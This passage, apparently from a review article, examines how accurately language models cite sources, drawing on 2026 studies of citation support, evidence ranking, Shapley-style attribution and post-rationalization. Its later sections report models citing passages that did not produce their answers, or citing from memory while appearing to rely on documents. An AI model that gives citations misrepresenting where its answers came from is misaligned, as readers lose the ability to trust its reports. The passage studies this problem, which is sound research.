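
When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. The scoring may also contribute, because it compares each claim with one page at a time. A claim that combines two pages, like the sentence about card balances above, can be marked unsupported by both, and a model that has read more pages can combine more of them.

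Their scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a 2025 study measured citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. That study used DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks from which Onweller and colleagues drew some of their queries. Newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at citing. The later scores could be lower partly because Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.

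In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models the same sections of medical guidelines for each of 222 questions, so the models did not have to find sources themselves. The models had to follow each claim with a short, exact quote that supported it. Eleven of them attached an accurate quote to more than 90% of their claims, but the share of claims with full support ranged from 13% to 78%.

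The difference is clearest for Claude Opus 5, which gave an accurate quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Nearly all the other quotes supported part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, and the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So the text supported most of the claims, but the model had quoted too little of it or the wrong part.

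The table gives the best model of each family in both studies. The last two columns are for the same models.

| Family | Onweller and colleagues: web page supports claim | Zhang and colleagues: model's quote fully supports claim | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76.8% (Opus 4.5) | 37.1% (Opus 5) | 85.1% |
| GPT | 58.8% (GPT-5.2) | 78.3% (GPT-5 Mini) | 92.8% |
| Gemini | 48.5% (3.1 Pro) | 73.5% (3.8 Flash) | 92.2% |
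| DeepSeek | not tested | 72.0% (V4 Pro) | 92.3% |
| GLM | not tested | 36.3% (GLM-5.2) | 81.6% |
| Kimi | not tested | 33.1% (K3) | 88.4% |

The model families rank differently in the two studies. Claude comes first when a whole web page may count as support, but falls far behind GPT and Gemini when a short quote has to support the claim. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest score of any closed model in May and the highest score of all in September. Neither study is enough to conclude that one family is better at citing evidence. In every family, a sizable share of claims lacks full support, which fits the view that the weakness is general. But the last column suggests that in the medical test the claims were mostly sound, and that much of the problem was choosing the evidence.

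#### Agents that pass notes to each other

Some research systems divide the work among several language models, called agents. One agent searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in three open-source systems of this kind. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model.

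They also traced errors back to the agent that made them. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, and most of those were faulty citations for information that was in its notes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited an agent's internal notes, which the reader can't open. These are partly bookkeeping failures, so they are a weaker test of whether a model can recognize good evidence.

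Two simple changes seem to help. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of queries, but that gain is not much bigger than the standard errors (3.9 and 3.2 points). Replacing the notes with extracts from the sources raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

#### Wrong answers and wrong evidence

The low scores so far don't show that models are worse at citing evidence than at answering questions. Walters and colleagues tested both skills on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. They counted a citation as a failure only if it contradicted the answer, a much lower bar than requiring full support. With a fixed set of search results, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a contradicting citation in 1.0% of its answers, GLM-5.3-Flash in 1.8% and the small Qwen3-8B in 9.4%. Luna got about 8% of the plain questions wrong and Qwen3-8B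 about 14%. On this measure, both models failed less often at citing evidence than at answering, though the two rates cover different mixes of questions.

Cited sources contradicted a model's claims more often when the model relied on the short previews in search results. Across the seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers cited a source that contradicted a claim when the model opened no page, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

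*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that matters because it examines the reasons behind correct answers. Six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families applied written rules to cases. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim, but only the second does so on the right grounds. The first cites a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver. The second accepts the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

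Between 25% and 77% of the models' correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. This supports the claim that models explain less accurately than they answer, at least for these three families. But the standard was strict, because a response had to cover every condition on the reference list, even if fewer were enough to justify the decision. In each family the larger model did better.

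#### What has improved

Models have improved most clearly at providing working links. More than half of Gemini's responses in the Tow Center's test had broken or invented links, while in May 2026 about 94% of the links from two newer Gemini models worked. The tasks differed, though, and an agent can copy a link from its search results. Exact quotation also seems close to solved for larger models.

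In at least one line of models, the share of claims that are fully supported has risen. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini fully supported 13% of its claims, GPT-5 Mini 78% and GPT-5.4 mini 60%. This large gain on a fixed test counts against the view that the weakness persists, although the newest model did worse than its predecessor.

### Putting sufficient evidence first

Citation precision and recall are computed over a set of evidence, so they don't change when a system reorders it. But the order matters to a reader with 40 sentences to get through. In January 2026 Alt and colleagues proposed a task called Evidence Ranking, in which a system orders all the candidate sentences for a reader who stops once she has enough to accept or reject the claim. Each redundant or irrelevant sentence before that point adds to what she has to read.

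The *minimal sufficient rank* (MSR) is the number of sentences she has read when the evidence first suffices. Some claims need more evidence than others, so the score compares this number with the lowest one that any order could achieve, the ideal minimal sufficient rank (IMSR):

$$\text{reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{\text{MSR} - \text{IMSR} + 1}$$

Checking the claim about the album "Telos" from the first section takes two sentences, one that names the band as Forevermore and one that says it formed in Indianapolis. In the paper's example, the reader has to read three sentences to get both, so the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. An ordinary reciprocal rank would be 1/3, and a perfect order would get only 1/2. With the adjustment, a perfect order always scores 1, one unneeded sentence lowers the score to 0.5, and two lower it to 0.33.

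#### One sentence at a time

Alt and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. Each claim comes with about 13 to 42 candidate sentences on average, depending on the dataset. About a third of the claims need only one sentence, and the rest need two or more.

They compared two ways to rank sentences. In one-shot ranking, the model orders all the sentences at once. In incremental ranking, it picks the best sentence, then repeatedly receives its earlier choices and picks the sentence that adds most to them, until none are left. This way, the model can skip sentences that repeat what it has already chosen.

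| Method | One-shot | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording and meaning | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Entailment model | 0.31 | not in main test |
| Model trained for ranking (ReasonRank-7B) | 0.67 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The entailment model did worst, probably because a sentence that supplies half the evidence neither proves nor refutes the claim. The model scores such a sentence as neutral, just as it does irrelevant sentences.

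The best average score, 0.75, came from GPT-4o with incremental ranking. It scored 1 on the 62.9% of claims where it put sufficient evidence in the earliest possible place. It must have averaged about 0.33 on the rest, which is the score for two wasted sentences. Most of the difficulty came from claims that need several sentences of evidence. GPT-4o scored 0.94 when one sentence was enough, 0.73 when the claim needed two and 0.51 when it needed three or more.

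Alt and colleagues compared more models on half of the claims. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini scored 0.88 and 0.87, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the standard Qwen3-235B all scored 0.83. This half was evidently easier, since GPT-4o's score on the full set, the best main result, was 0.75. o3's 0.88 should therefore be compared with 0.83. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored only 0.63, but it often discussed the evidence at length and then failed to name a sentence, so its score may reflect how well it followed the output format more than how well it judged evidence. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and o3's good results suggest that newer reasoning models would do better.

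#### Does ranking help readers?

In a small user study, five computer science students checked 100 claims. For some claims, they received GPT-4o's incremental ranking and could stop reading at any point. For others, they received a fixed selection of sentences that a model had chosen. They reached the right verdict 94% of the time with the ranking and 74% with the selection. They also read fewer sentences with the ranking, an average of 2.48 compared with 3.85. A full check required an average of at least 1.88 sentences.

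Most of the difference in accuracy came from claims that the students couldn't decide, which made up 5% of cases with the ranking and 23% with the selection. Good ordering probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because a student who was unsure could ask for another sentence with the ranking but not with the selection. A ranking in random order would have shown how much the order contributed.

#### Order within a sufficient set

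The score ignores the order of sentences within a sufficient set. A reader needs both the Forevermore sentence and the Indianapolis sentence, whichever comes first. The original datasets also list each set without an order, so Alt and colleagues had no reference for a finer ranking. They suggest that future work could test which order is easiest to follow, but that would measure clarity rather than the importance of each sentence.

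A perfect score therefore shows that a model can tell which sentences are enough and keep out the others, but not that it can say which piece of evidence matters most. When a claim needs only one sentence, that sentence should rank first. For "Telos", removing either sentence leaves the reader unable to refute the claim, and the benchmark gives no reason to rank one above the other.

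## What it means for one piece of evidence to matter most

Each of the two "Telos" sentences is *necessary*, because the reader can't refute the claim without it, but neither is *sufficient* by itself. A third measure, the *Shapley value*, divides the credit for an outcome among all the evidence.

| Measure | Everyday question |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Would it have turned out differently without this? |
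| Sufficiency | Would this have been enough on its own? |
| Shapley value | What share of the credit does this deserve? |

All three measures rank the two "Telos" sentences equally, but they often disagree about other evidence. The outcome can be a reader's verdict, a model's output or an event in the world, so the same measures apply to support, dependence and cause.

### Necessity and sufficiency

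The usual definitions come from research on causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, take them from earlier work by Pearl:

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

Here $x$ means the possible cause was present, $y$ means the outcome occurred, and a prime means "not". A subscript marks a supposition, so $y_x$ means the outcome would have occurred if the cause had been present. When both the cause and the outcome occurred, the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. When neither occurred, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome.

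Tian and Pearl illustrate the difference with a made-up lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who took a painkiller. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 people who took it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 people who did not take it. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died.

The experiment implies that 1.4% of people would die if nobody took the drug. Non-users who died already make up 1.4% of the people who chose for themselves (28 of 2,000), so they account for all the deaths that would have happened anyway. The users who died, including Mr. A, would therefore have lived without the drug, and PN is 100%. The experiment alone would have suggested only 12.5%.

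Mr. B, who survived without taking the drug, wonders whether to start. His risk of dying from it is the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is between 0.2% and 3.1% based on the same data. So the drug probably wouldn't kill Mr. B, even though it was decisive in Mr. A's death.

Tian and Pearl had to infer these probabilities from groups of people because nobody can rerun Mr. A's life. An experimenter can give a language model the same case again. Pawar and colleagues score a factor's necessity as the share of runs in which changing it changes the output. They score its sufficiency as the share in which the output stays the same when they keep that factor and remove the other changeable information.

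Under this version of sufficiency, if a lender's model rejects even a blank application, every field gets a perfect score for a rejection. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a version that avoids this problem by subtracting the model's output when all the fields are missing.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to estimate what each player in a game could expect to gain from playing. It has become a central idea in cooperative game theory, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). In explanations, the items of evidence are the players.

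Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ items, and let $v(S)$ be the result when only the items in a set $S$ are present. For a yes-or-no outcome, $v(S)$ is 1 if the outcome still occurs and 0 if it does not. The three measures of an item $i$ are then

$$\text{removal} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \qquad \text{keeping alone} = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

$$\text{Shapley value} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

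The removal score measures necessity, and the keeping-alone score measures sufficiency. The Shapley value is easier to follow as a procedure than as a formula, and *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) also defines it that way. The procedure adds the items one at a time, and an item's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

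Covert and colleagues point out that all three measures are weighted averages of what an item adds to sets of other items. Removal counts only what the item adds when everything else is present, and keeping alone counts only what it adds to nothing. The Shapley value covers every set in between. It is also the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Items that always add the same amount get equal shares.
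- An item that never adds anything gets zero.
- An item's share of two outcomes combined is the sum of its shares of each.

The last three properties also hold for removing an item and for keeping it alone, so adding up to the total is the property that distinguishes the Shapley value. The Shapley value also requires more computation: removal takes one run per item plus the original, while exact Shapley values for the 21 loan fields in the first section would take $2^{21}$ runs, or about 2.1 million, so researchers usually estimate them.

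### Duplicates and shortcuts

Two small cases show how the measures come apart. In the *duplicate case*, the reader of the "Telos" claim has three sentences:

- A: the album is by Forevermore.
- B: a repetition of A in other words.
- C: Forevermore formed in Indianapolis.

She can refute the claim if she has C and at least one of A and B.

In the *shortcut case*, sentence A refutes the claim directly by calling "Telos" an album by an Indianapolis band. According to B, the album is by Forevermore, and according to C, Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. She now needs either A alone or both B and C.

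To find the Shapley values, go through the six orders in which she could read the sentences and note which one completes the refutation.

| Reading order | Duplicate case | Shortcut case |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | A |
| A, C, B | C | A |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | C | C |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | B |

In the duplicate case, C completes the refutation in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B each complete it in one order, so each gets 1/6. In the shortcut case, A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each.

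| | Removal (A, B, C) | Keeping alone (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate case | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Shortcut case | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Removing one sentence at a time shows that C is indispensable in the duplicate case, but in the shortcut case it suggests that no sentence matters, because the reader can do without any single sentence. Keeping only one sentence at a time finds the shortcut, but it gives every sentence a score of zero in the duplicate case, where no sentence is enough alone.

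The Shapley value picks out the leading sentence in both cases, but a share of 2/3 does not show whether removing that sentence would change the outcome. Removing C in the duplicate case prevents the refutation, while removing A in the shortcut case changes nothing. A share of 1/2 is also ambiguous. Each of the two original "Telos" sentences gets 1/2 because the reader needs both. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical items also get 1/2 each when either one is enough, so the Shapley value does not show that one of them is redundant.

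#### Why repeated evidence looks unimportant

In the duplicate case, sentences A and B each get a removal score of 0 because the other still contains the fact they share. Yet the reader can't refute the claim without that fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) discusses the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing one agent may show no effect because another supplies the same content.

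The Shapley value reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Shapley's 1967 paper includes a market in which a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets 0.667 and the owners of the right gloves get 0.167 each, as in the duplicate case. With one left glove and eight right gloves, the owners of the right gloves get 0.014 each.

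Likewise, if eight sentences say that the album is by Forevermore, their combined share is 1/9, compared with 1/2 when only one does. The reader needs the fact just as much, but its share falls because it is easier to find.

Whether the low value of duplicates is a flaw depends on the purpose. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to value the documents behind an AI summary, and treats the low value of duplicates as an advantage because it rewards creators for unique content. *MaxShapley* (2025), which credits the sources behind AI search answers, gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. But an auditor who wants to know which facts an answer depended on could overlook the best-documented one.

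The auditor can avoid this by treating A and B as one item. Removing both prevents the refutation, so the shared fact ties with C on all three measures. The auditor has to recognize that the sentences are duplicates, which is harder when they only partly overlap.

She could also look for sets of evidence instead of scoring single items. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties for sets. A set is sufficient if keeping only that set roughly preserves the output, and necessary if removing it leaves the output close to what the model would give without any of the evidence. The smallest such sets are:

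| | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate case | A and C; B and C | C; A and B |
| Shortcut case | A; B and C | A and B; A and C |

These sets describe each case fully, which none of the three scores does. In the shortcut case, they also show how a sufficient explanation can mislead. "A" is a correct and complete reason to reject the claim, but if A is discredited, B and C still refute it.

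### Why no single order suits every purpose

In the two cases above, one measure may tie two sentences that another ranks differently, but no two measures rank them in opposite orders. Opposite rankings are possible when pieces of evidence have effects of different sizes. In the credit example from the first section, a short history and high balances together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

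| Factor | Removal | Keeping alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| High balances | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

History and balances tie for first when ranked by removal and tie for last when ranked by keeping each factor alone. The removal order suits an applicant who can fix only one problem. The keeping-alone order suits a lender who wants to know which single problem would be a warning sign in an otherwise clean file. Only the Shapley values add up to the 9.5 points that the four factors contributed, so they suit someone who has to divide up the whole score.

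Pawar and colleagues found similar disagreement in practice. They compared how the three factors that a model cited for its choice of a financial advisor ranked by necessity and by sufficiency. Across eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35.

### The choice of replacement

All three measures require removing evidence, but removing a value from a form leaves an empty field. Covert and colleagues list many ways to fill it, including zeros, default values and values drawn from other cases. The choice can change both the scores and their order.

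Suppose a simple screening model rejects applicants only if their card balances are above 80% of their limits and they have held their job for less than a year. An applicant has balances at 91% and seven months in her job. The model treats a missing balance as no debt, and a missing job tenure as no job. Among past applicants, 70% had balances of 80% or less, and 90% had held their job for at least a year. The necessity scores are then:

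| Replacement | Balances | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar value (85%; ten months) | 0 | 0 |
| Contrasting value (10%; ten years) | 1 | 1 |
| Blank | 1 | 0 |
| Value from a random past applicant | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Balances matter more if the experimenter blanks the fields, while job tenure matters more if the experimenter fills them with values from past applicants. All eight scores are correct for the same model and applicant, but they compare the applicant with different alternatives. Replacing her values with similar ones shows whether a small improvement would have helped her, and replacing them with random ones shows how she compares with a typical applicant.

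Pawar and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in the advisor test by replacing each fact a model cited about the client with a contrasting value or with "UNKNOWN".

| Fact cited | Contrasting value changed the choice | "UNKNOWN" changed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Second | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Third | 32.2% | 25.4% |

The average order is the same in both columns, although averages can hide reversals in individual cases. On a separate set of clients, replacing the first fact with a similar value changed the choice 41.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a contrasting value. The order also stayed the same for these clients, unlike in the test on risky prompts described in the second section.

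Sufficiency scores are at least as sensitive to the choice of replacements, because the experimenter has to replace everything except one item. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of alternative inputs but not another. They therefore argue that researchers should state the range, and propose having the model generate inputs that fit its explanation.

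The amount of text a test keeps can also affect how accurate a method looks. Some tests hide words at random but are more likely to keep the words a method scores highly. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) note that a method that scores every word highly keeps more of the text, and may look more accurate for that reason alone. They therefore compared methods on Llama and Mistral models with the amount of retained text held equal. Their own method did well when the test removed important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

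### Can a ranking be wrong?

If importance has several meanings, a defender of language models could argue that a bad ranking is a good answer to a different question. Some theory supports this objection. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine desirable properties of such explanations and proves that no method can have them all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the Shapley value is not a natural fit for what people want from explanations, so it can't simply settle disputes between the other two meanings.

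The objection also applies to some tests of models. Pawar and colleagues told each model to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different (necessity) and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency), but did not say which to favor when the two conflict. Since the two rankings often differ, a model that ranked factors perfectly by sufficiency could score badly on necessity. It is harder to excuse models that scored poorly on both, such as Haiku 4.5, whose rankings in the advisor test had correlations of only 0.15 with necessity and 0.27 with sufficiency.

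But some rankings are wrong under every reasonable meaning. Late payments add 3 points to the risk score and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Late payments therefore rank higher however one weights the possible combinations, and a language model that ranks inquiries higher is wrong. A language model is also wrong if it cites a field the credit model ignores, since that field scores zero on all three measures.

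Game theorists have a similar test for yes-or-no outcomes, called *desirability*. One item is at least as desirable as another if it can replace the other in any sufficient set and the set remains sufficient. In the shortcut case, A is strictly more desirable than B because A can replace B in the set of B and C, but B can't replace A in the set containing only A. *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) notes that the Shapley value and many related measures never rank the less desirable item higher. The tests of removing an item and keeping it alone never do so either, though they may leave the two items tied.

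Desirability can compare any two items in a set of three or fewer, according to *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008). That is why the measures never ranked two items in opposite orders in the duplicate and shortcut cases. With four or more items, desirability may not be able to compare some pairs.

The objection holds for pairs like these, where neither item is ahead in every combination. It also holds for true ties, such as A and B in the duplicate case, where a scorer who accepts only one order penalizes an arbitrary choice. The four credit factors form six pairs. All three measures rank late payments above inquiries and leave history and balances tied. The order of the other four pairs depends on the measure, so without a stated purpose, a model's ranking can be shown to be wrong only if it puts inquiries above late payments.

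## Whether the cited source produced the answer

In the duplicate case above, removing one of two sentences with the same content changed nothing. Models have often already learned in training what a cited document says, which creates the same kind of duplicate. In the earlier example of Germany's capital, deleting the document that names Berlin would probably not change the answer, even if the model had used it. So removal alone can't show whether the model used the document or post-rationalized (answered first and cited afterwards).

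### Correct and faithful citations

In their December 2024 paper, Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. For a citation to be correct, the document only has to support the statement, so a correct citation can be unfaithful. Citation precision and recall measure only correctness.

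| | Document supports the statement | Document does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Document affected the statement | Faithful citation | The model misread the document |
| Document did not affect it | Correct but unfaithful citation | Wrong citation |

Post-rationalization can produce either kind of citation in the bottom row. Wallat and colleagues imagine a second document that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife. A model that already has its answer and looks for a passage containing "Berlin" could cite either document.

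They also describe two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get the same answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. An unfaithful citation could pass both tests, but failing either one is evidence that a citation is unfaithful.

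### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for RAG. The model answered real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each question. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the phrase to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone is not evidence, so the model had no good reason to cite that passage for it.

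The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates exclude the answers in which the phrase did not reappear, about a third of them all.

#### The 2026 reproduction

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

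1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", it names Heath Ledger and cites an article about him.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words with the most letters from that sentence, here "Heath Ledger plays the". It adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
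3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in place of the original.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one. If that sentence now cites the altered passage, the citation counts as post-rationalized.

In this example the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

A moved citation is informative only if the model would not have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a run on the same passages without the planted words:

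$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

If the model had ignored a passage, removing the words restores the original input. The model gives the same output for the same input in this experiment, so it ignores the passage again and the control rate is zero. For a passage borrowed from another question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

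The control matters most for a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited such passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization, because the rate without the planted words was 100%, as Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the answer cited. A fair count includes only citations that moved to the same claim. On that count, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

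The earlier study had no such control, but this doesn't explain its 57% rate, which is for uncited passages, where the control rate should be about zero. That rate is four times as high as Khan and Bhuyan's highest for the same Qwen model. One likely reason is that Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original, whereas Qwen had to choose one.

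#### One citation in seven

Khan and Bhuyan took about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The table shows how often a claim's citation moved to a passage that the model had not cited before.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
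| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the base model's rate on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate was one in 11 on QAMPARI and only one in 34 on RAGTruth. The prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

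#### Training on correct answers alone

The other three columns are for search agents, which learn to send queries to a search engine, read the results and answer. Their developers started from the same Qwen model and used reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward depended on how well the agent's final answer matched a reference answer, and R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation pointed to the passage that produced the answer.

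This training made little difference to the citations. In 12 comparisons with the base model, the only statistically significant change was R-Search's on RAGTruth, and it was for the worse. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The study can't show that reinforcement learning caused R-Search's worse result, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data with a different method.

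The agents also worked in unfamiliar conditions, with five fixed passages and no chance to search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. If it skipped the questions whose answers are hardest to cite correctly, its rate would look better than it should.

A moved citation can also be interpreted in more than one way. Khan and Bhuyan mention that it may be legitimate, since the altered passage does contain the claim's words and the model was told to answer only from the passages. Even if the citation doesn't reflect where the answer came from, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words. The planting test is good evidence that citations follow wording, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

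### Changing the fact itself

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests where an answer came from by replacing a number, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and asking the question again. If the model gives the false value, its answer depended on the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it answered from memory.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, using the year in the altered passages. The answer is wrong, but its citations are faithful. When the altered passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, the same model still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

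| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest models put citations on 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as on their other answers. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from memory.

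But models usually followed the documents even when they already knew the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without seeing any passages, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of those. So when a model already knows a fact, its answer may well still come from the document.

How often a model answers from memory depends on how the passage is edited. Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date might still rely on the passage when the date is plausible, so the test partly measures how well a model resists bad evidence. Incomplete edits can also inflate the rate. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut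 the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models, which check whether a passage supports an answer, could identify the answers that came from memory. The entailment models did no better than chance. The edits had removed the original value from the passages, and none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its answers from memory contained the value it gave. A competent entailment model should have detected this. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model that already has an answer cites a passage that agrees with it, so the answer passes the support check. That may well happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the cited passages didn't contain the answers. The result is better evidence that these entailment models were weak than that support checks can never help.

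### Removing or contradicting the evidence

*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 40 questions with several versions of the evidence. With a simple prompt, all three models declined to answer every question when the supporting passage was removed, even though they probably knew some of the answers, such as the year of the Sichuan earthquake. This is encouraging, but a model that declines may only be following its instructions, and the test doesn't show where its answer came from when the passage was present.

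The models differed more when Deswal kept the supporting passage and added one that contradicted it. Llama answered 27.5% of these questions instead of reporting the conflict, Qwen answered 20%, and Gemini answered 5% (two of the 40). The prompt also had a large effect. When Deswal instructed the models to classify the evidence before responding, Llama answered 77.5% of the questions with conflicting passages. With the same prompt, Qwen declined only 8 of the 40 questions that had no supporting passage.

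*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) reports a removal test on five small models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of the picture. Blacking out the cited regions turned 9.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.5% for random regions of the same size. The answers therefore depended more on the cited regions than on others. Most correct answers stayed correct after the removal, perhaps because other parts of the video contained the same information.

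Uncited documents can also affect a model's answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a question about two film directors' nationalities, removing one document at a time. The citations matched the reference evidence, but removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. This is a single example, and the method labels about half of the documents as influential by design, so the result can't show how common the problem is.

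### How a model chooses what to cite

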